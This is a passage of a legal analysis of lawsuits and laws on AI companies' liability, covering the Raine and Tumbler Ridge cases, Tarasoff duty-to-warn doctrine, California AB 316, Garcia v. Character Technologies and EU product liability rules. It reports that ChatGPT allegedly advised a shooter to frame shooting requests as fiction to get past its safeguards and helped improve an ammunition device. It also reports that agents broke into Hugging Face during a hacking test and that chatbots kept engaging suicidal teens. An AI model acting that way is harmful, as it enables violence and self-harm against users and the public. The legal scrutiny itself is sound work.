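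The number of conversations OpenAI ended is therefore a poor measure of its care. It matters more how often the model gave Adam information that could help him harm himself, and whether OpenAI had a practical way to prevent those answers without abandoning him.

### When a company knows what its computers contain

A company has no mind of its own, so the law needs rules for when information inside it counts as its knowledge. These rules differ between criminal and civil cases and between countries, and judges developed most of them for information that people remembered or kept in files.

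English criminal law traditionally used the identification doctrine, which treats the knowledge of a company's "directing mind and will" as the company's own. In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971), a shop advertised washing powder at a reduced price but charged the full price, because its manager had failed to check the shelves. The House of Lords held that the manager of one shop among hundreds was too junior for his fault to count as Tesco's. In 2023, Parliament extended the doctrine to senior managers for economic crimes. California similarly limits punitive damages against a company to cases where an officer, director or managing agent was personally at fault.

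An unread score fails this test because no senior person knew of it. The decision to change the Model Spec fits it much better. If executives approved the new rules knowing that the change would put suicidal users at greater risk, their knowledge would count as OpenAI's.

American law usually makes it easier for claimants to prove that a company knew something. Under agency rules, a company is treated as knowing what an employee learns on the job if the information matters to that employee's duties. A junior reviewer who read Adam's messages could therefore give OpenAI knowledge of them. But the rule requires a person, and American courts have generally treated computer programs as tools of the people who use them, so a classifier flagging the messages would not give OpenAI knowledge under this rule.

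Courts have sometimes combined what several employees know. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer withdrew more than $10,000 in cash on 31 occasions, each time by presenting several smaller cheques at once. The law required the bank to report cash transactions above that amount, but it did not. Some employees knew about the withdrawals, and others may have known more about the reporting rules. The trial judge told the jurors they could treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of what its employees knew. The federal appeals court in Boston approved this instruction, reasoning that a company should not escape liability by dividing information among its staff.

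A court applying the collective knowledge doctrine to OpenAI might combine an engineer's knowledge that the classifier detects messages about self-harm, a policy writer's knowledge that the guidelines keep such conversations going, and a product manager's knowledge that many users are teenagers. OpenAI would then count as knowing that ChatGPT continues to talk to suicidal minors after a flag, but not as knowing about Adam, because no employee knew about him. To include his scores, a court would have to extend the doctrine from what employees know to what the company's databases contain.

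Some judges would resist even the original version. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to use collective knowledge to prove fraud against the government in *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* It worried that a jury could combine pieces of innocent information into a guilty state of mind. The *Bank of New England* court also required proof that the bank had acted wilfully, and found it partly in the bank's indifference to its reporting duties.

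The closest decision about a computer's knowledge is a contract case, *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). A fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led a trading program to sell at about 250 times the market price. The exchange cancelled the trades and argued that the seller must have known the price was a mistake. A majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal held that the program had no knowledge and that the court should look at what its programmer knew or believed. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. The majority's approach would attribute to OpenAI the knowledge of the people who built the classifier, who expected it to flag some suicidal users but had never heard of Adam. The unread score would matter more under Lord Mance's approach, because a reasonable person who saw 377 flags on one teenager's account would have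 been alarmed.

Constructive knowledge, which is what a defendant would have known after taking reasonable care, fits the flags best. In *Ortega v. Kmart* (2001), a customer slipped on a puddle of milk and could not prove how long it had been there. The California Supreme Court held that a jury could infer from the lack of an inspection within a reasonable time that the puddle had been there long enough for the shop to find it.

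The Raines can likewise argue that a careful company would have examined the scores. OpenAI can answer that reading every flag would be impossible. In a memorandum accompanying Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), lawyers for other claimants put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 700 million in August 2025. But a simple program could have counted the flags on each account and sent the most alarming accounts to a reviewer. Hundreds of flags on one account are better evidence than a single high score, although some novelists and psychology students would trigger them too. The Raines would need to show how many accounts such a rule would select and whether reviewers could have handled them.

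Any rule about unread scores will also affect what companies choose to monitor. If a score counts as knowledge only after an employee reads it, a company can protect itself by letting nobody read the scores. If every score counts, the safest course may be to run no classifier. A constructive knowledge standard reduces both problems because courts would consider what a careful company would have monitored. A company without a classifier may then be as exposed to liability as one that ignores its classifier's warnings.

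The scores matter most to the claim that OpenAI should have done something for Adam specifically. They matter less to the claim that it designed ChatGPT carelessly, which requires only that OpenAI could foresee harm to users like him. What OpenAI knew would matter even less under strict liability for a defective design. OpenAI disputes knowledge in other cases too. It has told a Florida court that it could not have known what a gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, though that case also raises the separate question of whether OpenAI had a duty to warn third parties.

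### The coordinated cases in December 2026

On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the Superior Court of California ordered the coordination of twelve cases against OpenAI from several counties, including *Raine*, and recommended San Francisco as the site. Coordination lets one judge handle evidence and legal questions that the cases share. OpenAI supported it, while Matthew Raine and another claimant, First County Bank, opposed it. Murphy halted all twelve cases until a coordination judge took over. In the meantime, OpenAI could not challenge the complaints, and neither side could ask the court to order the release of more evidence.

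More families then sued. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents some of them, announced three new cases in October. By 1 December, there were 33 coordinated lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI was arguing that ChatGPT is a service and not a product, which would take the cases outside product liability law. If Schulman agrees, the families will depend more on negligence, and what OpenAI knew or should have known will matter more.

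Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April Judge Richard Seeborg declined to pause a related federal lawsuit about two deaths because the state proceedings would not resolve all its claims.

Knowledge is easier to show in some of the newer cases. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* (2026) describes the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father alleges that ChatGPT did not end the conversation or alert emergency services after Mathias expressed suicidal thoughts. Because the Raines' lawsuit had by then been public for about eight months, his family does not need a theory about unread scores to show that people at OpenAI knew of the general danger. They would still have to prove what the company could have done and that it would have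 saved him.

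## The closed account before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

The Raines have yet to show that anyone at OpenAI read their son's messages. In the lawsuits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, OpenAI accepts that its staff investigated the attacker's account and closed it eight months before the attack. The plaintiffs' main complaint is that the company did not then call the police.

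### What OpenAI's staff decided

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar. Lawyers for a girl badly injured in the school shooting say the flag was for "gun violence activity and planning" (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). Staff examined the account and considered telling the police, but only banned the account. Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting.

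On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police once it learned of the attack.

People read the conversations, so it hardly matters here whether an automated score counts as knowledge. It is less clear how many people read them and what they recommended. McHugh writes in *When The AI Says To Kill* that about a dozen employees suggested a report to the police. In *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, the plaintiffs' law firm, Edelson, writes that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some of them wanted to contact the police. McIntyre (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* that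 the plaintiffs attribute the recommendation to two reviewers. The lower figures come from the plaintiffs' side, which would gain most from a high one, and that is a reason to prefer them.

The two sides also disagree about who overruled the reviewers. In September 2026 some plaintiffs blamed Chris Lehane's global affairs team, which handles public relations, and said that Altman had ratified the decision. They made this claim "on information and belief", meaning that they believed it but could not yet prove it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part, and said the investigators report to Kwon himself. Who made the decision could affect punitive damages, which in California require personal fault by someone senior.

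Under its threshold at the time, OpenAI referred a user to the police only when it saw an "imminent and credible risk" that the user would seriously hurt someone else. 1News (2026) reported the company's explanation that Van Rootselaar's account showed no credible or imminent planning. Credibility and imminence are separate conditions, so if the reviewers thought the threat credible, as the plaintiffs allege, the rule still required violence to be close. Even a reviewer who had foreseen the date of the attack might have concluded in June that an event eight months away was not imminent.

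OpenAI changed its approach within weeks of the shooting. Ann O'Leary, its vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that the company would refer the same account to police "if it were discovered today", as The Logic reported. BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police* reports that mental health and behavioural professionals now help review difficult cases, and that the criteria take better account of users who do not mention a target, a method or a date. O'Leary also promised direct contacts with Canadian police. In March, Solomon also asked the company to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year, according to Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*.

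Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police. The apology and O'Leary's letter look like admissions, but American federal courts generally do not accept later precautions as proof of negligence, because companies might then hesitate to take them. If OpenAI disputes that a lower threshold was workable, the plaintiffs could still use the new procedure to show that it was.

### The lawsuits

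Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in April 2026. Thirty more people who had been at the school, including teachers, students and a principal, sued on 2 September. British Columbia sued on 21 September, according to AFP's *British Columbia sues OpenAI in US court over Canada school shooting* (2026). By mid-November, 41 lawsuits were before Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California. The victims and their families accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter.

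According to *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026), OpenAI asked Corley in September to dismiss the cases, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. The individual plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California, and that British Columbia's rules could limit some families to recovering little more than funeral costs. On 18 November OpenAI argued that the cases should also be dismissed because it had no duty to warn the police and because the First Amendment, which protects free speech, covers conversations with chatbots.

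Corley had not decided either question by early December. On 3 December she rejected OpenAI's request to keep the quoted chats secret, allowing only narrow redactions, for example of advice on making weapons (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026).

### The power to warn

In the earlier cases, a system detected a harm and carried on. OpenAI did stop serving Van Rootselaar, at least on the account it knew about, and a ban is the strongest form of refusal a deployer has. But she could still carry out an attack without ChatGPT. After closing the account, OpenAI could only reduce the danger by telling someone who could act.

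Suppose Webb's brother had lent him a knife, then read in a letter that Webb wanted to kill somebody. He takes the knife back but tells no one. He has refrained from helping Webb, and volitional capacity concerns only that. He clearly could have reported the threat, but the dispute is over whether he had to. Under the general American rule that Justice Kruger restated in *Brown*, he did not, unless he had a special relationship with Webb or the victim.

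Some of the plaintiffs' claims avoid this problem because they concern help that ChatGPT gave. According to The Canadian Press, Mother Jones reported that the chatbot advised Van Rootselaar to present shooting scenarios as fiction to get around its safeguards, and suggested improvements to an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer. If so, a court could find that OpenAI had itself created a risk, and the plaintiffs would not need to prove a special relationship. The First Amendment argument applies more naturally to these claims, since a duty to call the police would not penalise anything ChatGPT wrote.

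OpenAI says the plaintiffs quote the chats selectively. It says in the unsealed motion, as reported in the Chinese news article *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (IT之家, 2026), that ChatGPT refused more than 1,800 of Van Rootselaar's requests and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These figures are evidence that the model often recognised harm and refused. They may also help the plaintiffs, because 1,800 refusals is unusual for one user and the company could have counted them. How much the figures help either side depends largely on how many of the refusals came after the ban, on the account that OpenAI says it had not linked to her.

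### Tarasoff v. Regents

The plaintiffs' best authority for a duty to warn is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 decision of the California Supreme Court. Lior (2026) recounts the facts in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*. Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient at a university hospital, said during treatment that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. His doctors decided he needed to be hospitalized and told the campus police, who found him rational and released him after he promised to stay away from her. He later killed her. Her parents sued the university's clinicians and police because nobody had warned the family.

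Justice Tobriner, who wrote the *Drew* decision on insanity two years later, began from the rule that nobody has to control another person's conduct. He found an exception for therapists because of their relationship with the patient, even though the therapists in this case had no relationship with Tarasoff herself. When a therapist determines, or by the standards of the profession should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect the foreseeable victim, for example by warning her or telling the police.

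The campus police also knew about Poddar, but the court held that they had no duty to warn Tarasoff because they had no special relationship with her or Poddar. Knowing about a danger was therefore not enough to create the duty. OpenAI's position depends largely on whether a court sees it as more like the therapists or the police.

California put the therapists' duty into a statute in 1985. Lior counts 29 states that now require therapists to warn or protect, 17 that permit it and four that have not recognised such a duty.

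The victim also has to be identifiable. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a boy from custody although he had said he would kill some young child in his neighbourhood. Within a day, he killed a five-year-old. The California Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn local parents, because the boy had not threatened an identifiable child. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege that the reviewers saw a threat "against real people". Under *Thompson*, the plaintiffs may need to show that the chats pointed to particular people, or at least to the school.

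If the cases moved to Canada, the law there might more readily treat a school as an identifiable target. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), a man awaiting sentence had told a psychiatrist that he planned to kill prostitutes in one Vancouver neighbourhood. The Supreme Court of Canada allowed the psychiatrist to reveal this and accepted that a threatened group could be identifiable. It required the threat to create a sense of urgency but not to specify a date. However, the court did not decide that the psychiatrist had to reveal the threat.

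OpenAI's June 2025 threshold was wider than the *Tarasoff* duty because it covered harm to anyone, but narrower because it required the danger to be imminent. Applying *Tarasoff* would therefore not simply have made the company's rule stricter.

### Whether an AI company resembles a therapist

Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, argues that ChatGPT played a therapist-like role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI answers that neither it nor ChatGPT is a "licensed psychotherapist". It can also cite *Nally*, the decision about the pastors.

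OpenAI is right about the licence, but judges created the *Tarasoff* duty before any statute mentioned it, so courts could extend it. A greater weakness in Stacey's comparison is that Van Rootselaar confided in a chatbot, while the people who recognised the danger were investigators looking for misuse. They were not treating her, and they ended her relationship with the company by closing the account. But ending a relationship is a poor reason to escape the duty, because a therapist who dismissed a patient immediately after hearing his plan to kill would have just as much reason to warn the victim.

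Lior would base the duty on special knowledge about a person for whom one has some responsibility. She argues that courts could, in one respect, impose it more easily on AI companies than on therapists, because a therapist who gives a warning breaks a strong promise of confidentiality that a software company usually has not made. The duty would also keep the lawsuit within ordinary negligence. A jury would consider what staff did with a warning, without having to decide whether a chatbot is a product or why it produced a particular sentence.

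She suggests starting with conversations that automated systems flag as dangerous. She considers Tumbler Ridge relatively straightforward because a classifier flagged the account and people then reviewed it. That makes it harder for OpenAI to claim ignorance than in the Florida State University case that Law360 reported.

Lior would also consider a duty to users who may harm themselves. Her example is *Gavalas v. Google*, in which a father says that Google's systems flagged his son's account 38 times in five weeks and that nobody restricted it before the son's suicide. A duty triggered by such flags would cover far more people than one triggered by a reviewer's judgement.

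### False alarms among hundreds of millions of users

Lior concedes that even trained therapists struggle to predict violence. A chat service faces a further difficulty because attackers are extremely rare among its users. The following numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose a service has 500 million users, and 50 of them will carry out a mass attack within a year after discussing it with the chatbot. A classifier flags 90 per cent of the attackers and one in a thousand other users. Reviewers read every flagged account and refer 80 per cent of the flagged attackers and 1 per cent of the other flagged users to the police.

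| Stage | Future attackers | Everyone else | Chance that a person is an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 50 | 499,999,950 | 1 in 10 million |
| Flagged by the classifier | 45 | About 500,000 | About 1 in 11,000 |
| Referred after review | 36 | About 5,000 | About 1 in 140 |

The last figure comes from dividing correct referrals by all referrals:

36 ÷ (36 + 5,000) ≈ 0.7 per cent

The classifier correctly clears 99.9 per cent of harmless users, but nearly all its flags are false because there are about ten million harmless users for every attacker. A flag alone could not justify sending police to someone's home. A one in 140 chance of a mass shooting might justify a visit, but police would also visit about 5,000 people who were not going to attack anyone. Edelson cites OpenAI's concern that unannounced police visits can distress a young person.

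The share of correct referrals depends heavily on the number of dangerous users. If the duty covered all serious violence and 5,000 users were going to commit it, the same procedure would produce about 3,600 correct referrals and 5,000 false ones, so 42 per cent would be correct. A duty confined to the rarest crimes would therefore produce the highest proportion of false referrals.

This arithmetic is a strong objection to automatic reporting, but a weaker defence of what OpenAI did in June 2025. Its staff had read Van Rootselaar's conversations and recommended calling the police. The less often they made that recommendation, the stronger the evidence that she was much more dangerous than the average flagged user. The plaintiffs could strengthen their case by obtaining the team's other recommendations and finding out how those users later behaved.

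A correct warning can also fail to prevent an attack. The campus police in *Tarasoff* knew about Poddar and let him go. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs will have to prove that Canadian police would probably have prevented the shooting, perhaps by looking for guns or arranging psychiatric care. McHugh doubts that closer monitoring of chats would prevent such attacks. The police would have had eight months to act, but they might have lost interest in that time.

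### Privacy

Lior's point about weak confidentiality is the least convincing part of her case. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles, and weak legal protection doesn't make this information less sensitive. She recognises that a therapist sees a limited number of patients while an AI company holds private information about millions of people, and that a broad duty could encourage surveillance.

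The Canadian law professor Michael Geist would rather have companies be open about how they handle such cases than require them to report to the police, as the title of his *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026) indicates. Eugene Volokh, a constitutional scholar whom McHugh interviewed, asks who would decide which speech is likely to lead to violence.

Privacy law probably did not prevent OpenAI from alerting the authorities. When the company tried to keep the chats sealed, it cited the Stored Communications Act, which limits what providers may disclose about users' messages. Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. Even where the Act does apply, it lets a provider tell the authorities about an emergency that threatens death or serious injury.

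The stronger privacy objection is that a duty to report could produce too many reports. If a company can be sued for staying silent but not for reporting a harmless person, its safest policy is to report whenever in doubt. The 5,000 needless visits in the example could then become 50,000. Courts could reduce this pressure by limiting the duty to cases where a trained reviewer had concluded, or plainly should have concluded, that the danger was serious.

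Some users would also switch to another service. According to OpenAI, Van Rootselaar complained about a newer version of ChatGPT after a series of cautious replies, wrote that she would switch to another AI tool, and then used ChatGPT over 90 per cent less. This is evidence about one user, and it comes from a defendant. But someone who leaves a service because it is cautious may also leave to avoid being reported to the police, and the less careful service they move to may have nobody reviewing its flags.

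### The incentive not to look

OpenAI is more exposed to these lawsuits because its staff reviewed the account. As with the unread scores in *Raine*, a rule that makes liability depend on what a reviewer knew gives a company a reason to employ fewer reviewers, and more attackers may then go unnoticed.

Lior expects courts to reject this kind of wilful blindness, since the danger is now well known. Her answer is stronger when a careful company would have followed up an earlier flag than when the company has no classifier at all. *Tarasoff* covers what a therapist should have determined, but a therapist's job already includes listening to the patient. A court would first have to hold that an AI company has a duty to examine its users' conversations, which is a much larger step than requiring it to act on what it has read.

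American law on child sexual abuse images provides a partial test of the objection. An online provider that learns of such images must report them, but it need not search for them. Many large companies search anyway, so a duty that depends on knowledge does not always stop companies from looking. But these companies have unusual reasons to search. Software can match known images with few errors, and no company wants a reputation for hosting them. Detecting a planned attack takes more judgement and produces more mistakes, so companies probably have a stronger incentive to avoid looking for one.

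A law requiring companies to search would remove this incentive, but a company that searches private messages on the state's orders may be acting as the state's agent. Lior warns that such searches could violate the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches.

Lawmakers could instead protect companies that review users' conversations carefully. California's statute similarly protects therapists, who meet their duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. An equivalent rule for AI companies could protect reasonable decisions by trained reviewers, whether or not they called the police, and treat a failure to review as evidence of carelessness. OpenAI would then have to justify its June 2025 decision by what its reviewers had read, but reading it would not put the company in a worse legal position.

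## Laws that make the machine's capacities irrelevant

The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs argue mainly about what OpenAI's staff knew and whether that knowledge obliged them to act. Other laws let a victim recover compensation without proving what anyone knew, and some stop a company from blaming its own model. Under these laws, a court does not need to decide whether a model recognised a harm or could have refused to help with it.

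### California's Assembly Bill 316

California Assembly member Maggy Krell introduced Assembly Bill 316 in January 2025. The final version passed the Assembly by 78 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316*, and took effect on 1 January 2026. It added one section of three clauses to the state's Civil Code.

Clause (a) of *Civil Code section 1714.46*, as published by Public.Law, defines artificial intelligence as an "engineered or machine-based system" that varies in its autonomy and can infer from its input how to generate outputs. A chatbot fits this definition, and a classifier probably does too, whether or not either understands anything.

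Clause (b) applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI. As Krell first introduced it, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) covered only those who developed or used the AI. "Modified" was added later, and it matters for companies that train a finished model further, because the extra training can weaken the model's refusals without the companies noticing. "Used" covers deployers as well as businesses that only give an agent a task.

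None of these defendants may plead that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Suppose Webb's brother had lent him a knife for cooking, with no reason to suspect anything. The brother could say that Webb's own decision to kill was the real cause of the death. Clause (b) prevents a company from making the same argument about its model. For example, OpenAI could not defend itself over the Hugging Face break-in by saying that its agents had chosen to attack.

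The clause removes a defence but creates no liability, so the claimant must still prove negligence, a defect or some other wrong. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

Clause (c) keeps every other defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. OpenAI could still argue that nobody could have foreseen that agents taking a hacking test would break into another company. This comes close to the defence that clause (b) bars, because an agent's conduct is often hard to foresee when it acts on its own. But foreseeability depends on what a careful company would have expected, so a claimant can answer with evidence of earlier incidents. Clause (b) also applies only to the independence of machines, so a company may still argue that a user's free decision caused the harm.

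The same clause lets a defendant show that others were partly at fault. California juries assign each responsible party a percentage of the fault. Since 1986 a defendant has generally had to pay only its own share of non-economic losses, such as pain, although the victim can still collect all the economic losses from any one defendant. Because the clause refers to the fault of "any other person or entity", a defendant might argue that the model is an entity. A court would probably reject this argument, since the model could not pay its share and assigning it one would in effect allow the barred defence.

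### Whether the company could have built it to refuse

A manufacturer's liability for a defective product is usually strict, and claimants against AI companies mostly allege a defect in the design. American courts use two main tests for design defects. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Under the risk-utility test, a court compares the product's dangers with its benefits and considers whether a safer design was feasible. Many states require the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design.

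California's leading case is *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), another opinion by Justice Tobriner. He held that a claimant may use either test. Once the claimant proves that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that its benefits outweighed its risks. Jurors may consider how serious and likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what that design's cost and disadvantages would have been.

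For a model that helped with a dangerous request, the obvious alternative design is a version that refuses. Whether the model could have been built that way is a question about the maker's control, not the model's. Under a control test, a court would examine Webb as he was when he killed, but under the risk-utility test it compares the model with another that the company could have sold. Whether the existing model was able to refuse makes no difference, and the claimant's case may even be easier if it was not.

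The experiments on refusal are useful evidence here because Yong and Bach's 50 safety examples and the training method in *HARC* are both alternative designs that have been built and tested. The company's best reply would be that other users would be worse off, because some repaired models also refuse many harmless requests.

A company that had no safer design available will usually win under the risk-utility test. Its liability therefore depends on whether it could have done otherwise, as Webb's liability would under a control test. In this respect, strict liability for a design is closer to negligence than its name suggests. But the jurors judge the design, so the claimant does not have to prove that the designers were careless or knew of the danger.

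### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023. The app lets users talk to chatbots that play fictional people, and he became attached to one based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. In February 2024 he killed himself moments after exchanging messages with it. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google.

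In May 2025 the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. Judge Anne Conway had to treat the allegations as true at that stage, so she decided only which claims Garcia could try to prove.

The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service and that product liability did not apply. Conway distinguished the app from the ideas expressed in it. Courts generally do not treat words or ideas as products, which is a problem for a claim based on what the chatbots wrote about sex or suicide. But Garcia also complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave its chatbots human mannerisms and offered no way to exclude indecent content. Conway held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from such design defects.

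That distinction is hard to apply when a chatbot fails to refuse. If a chatbot explains a method of suicide, the explanation is an idea expressed in words, but the company's training determined whether the chatbot would give it. None of Conway's examples of design choices was a failure to refuse, so her ruling only indirectly supports a claim that a company should have built its model to refuse. OpenAI is making the same argument about services in the coordinated California cases.

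In response to the negligence claim, the defendants said they had no special relationship with Sewell. Conway found no authority for treating control over an app as custody of its user. But Florida law also imposes a duty on anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others and who can control that risk. She held that the defendants had created such a risk by releasing the app, and pointed to the many allegations that they knew of its dangers. The relevant knowledge and control were the companies', not the chatbot's. While discussing free speech, she noted that the chatbot itself is not a "person" with constitutional rights.

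Only one of the two main claims against Google required Garcia to prove what the company knew. She alleged that Google had supplied technology for the app and helped to integrate it. As the maker of a defective component, Google could be liable without knowing of any defect. To prove aiding and abetting, Garcia had to show that Google actually knew of Character Technologies' wrongdoing, not just that it should have known. Conway found this claim plausible too, because Google's staff had allegedly reported dangers in LaMDA, an earlier model that Character Technologies' founders had worked on.

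The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman wrote that such early rulings could either give claimants false hope or let plaintiffs' lawyers "overrun and extinguish the AI industry". The settlement is not evidence for either prediction.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

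European law leaves less room for the argument about services. Directive 2024/2853, the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), defines software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or the customer uses it over the internet. It treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer, who is liable even when not at fault. But it does not count information as a product, so European courts may also have to decide whether a harmful answer is a defect in the software or just information.

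A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider foreseeable use, including predictable misuse by children, and a warning alone cannot make an unsafe product safe. A manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". This rule resembles the California rule on autonomy, but it is part of a scheme that creates liability.

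The directive also has a rule for products meant to prevent damage, and gives a smoke alarm as its example. If such a product fails to serve that purpose, the failure counts towards finding it defective. A company that sells a classifier for detecting suicidal messages could therefore face a claim because the classifier missed them, although nobody would say that the classifier had failed to use a capacity.

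Traditionally, manufacturers could escape liability by proving that a defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. Under the new rules they lose this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within their control. Control includes the ability to supply updates. OpenAI clearly controls a model that runs on its own computers. Alibaba can also publish a new version of Qwen, but it cannot make people who downloaded the old one replace it. A manufacturer is not liable if a cybersecurity update is missing only because the owner failed to install it.

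Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially, becomes liable as a manufacturer. Unless other safety rules define the threshold, two conditions apply:

1. The change affects the product's original performance, purpose or type, and the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee it.
2. The change creates a new hazard, alters the existing one or increases the risk.

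Further training that destroys a model's refusals easily meets the second condition, but it may not meet the first. Developers now know that such training can weaken refusals, and if a developer wrote this in its risk assessment, the modifier could argue that the change was foreseen. It would be odd if the developer's foresight protected the modifier. A court could avoid that result by finding that a company selling the altered model under its own name is a manufacturer anyway.

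The academics who made s1.1-7B would probably not be liable, because the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A company that built their model into a paid chat service would be liable for the defect instead.

#### Proof without opening the model

The claimant must normally prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Outsiders could rarely show what happened inside a commercial model, so the directive makes several allowances:

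- If a claimant presents a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused it.
- Once there is a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such a defect typically causes damage of that kind.
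- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The company can rebut each of these presumptions. But a claimant does not have to explain the inner workings of an AI system, so a court could find a defect without any evidence about harm signals or refusal directions.

One defence does depend on knowledge. A manufacturer is not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect using the most advanced scientific knowledge available while the manufacturer controlled the product. What the company knew does not matter. Someone who modifies a model and weakens its refusals could hardly use this defence today, because researchers have been publishing on the problem since at least 2024. In a survey updated in August 2026, the law firm Covington (2025) found that nine countries were keeping the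 defence, while Finland's draft law left it out.

#### Whom the directive leaves out

Under the directive, only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property or lost data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries the agent causes but not for money the agent loses. Because Hugging Face is a company, it could not have used the directive to recover its losses from the break-in.

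Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the rules into national law, and the rules cover only products that reach the market after that date. Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had passed their laws by August, according to Covington. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline. If a country is late, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can, but victims there generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company.

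### When a modifier or deployer takes on a provider's duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on companies and enforces them with fines, but does not itself compensate victims. For "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or emergency medicine, the heaviest duties fall on the provider, who develops the system or has it developed and offers it under its own name. The deployer, who uses the system, has lighter duties, including human oversight and monitoring.

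Under Article 25, another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A hospital would meet the third condition if it set a general chatbot to rank emergency patients. The original provider is then no longer the provider of that particular system, but it must still cooperate with the new one unless it had clearly ruled out such a change.

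General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have a separate rule. In guidelines published in 2025, the European Commission treats someone who modifies a model as a new provider if the further training uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. The makers of s1.1-7B were far below this threshold, since they used about a thousand examples, while Alibaba trained the Qwen model on trillions of tokens. The threshold is easy to apply, but it measures the amount of training, not the danger. A modifier could use very little computing power to stop a model from refusing harmful requests, and still have none of a provider's duties for the model under the Act. The same modifier might be fully liable under the product liability directive, because the increase in risk matters there.

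The two laws are connected because a breach of a mandatory safety rule can create a presumption of defect. But victims will have to wait for much of this help because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028.

### Claims that bring the company's knowledge back

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They coordinated the suits and share outside lawyers. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims about its products, particularly to parents. The examples of harm include help with violence and suicide, dangerous medical advice and encouragement of delusions. The suits also cite the Hugging Face break-in, and Iowa added a separate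 claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

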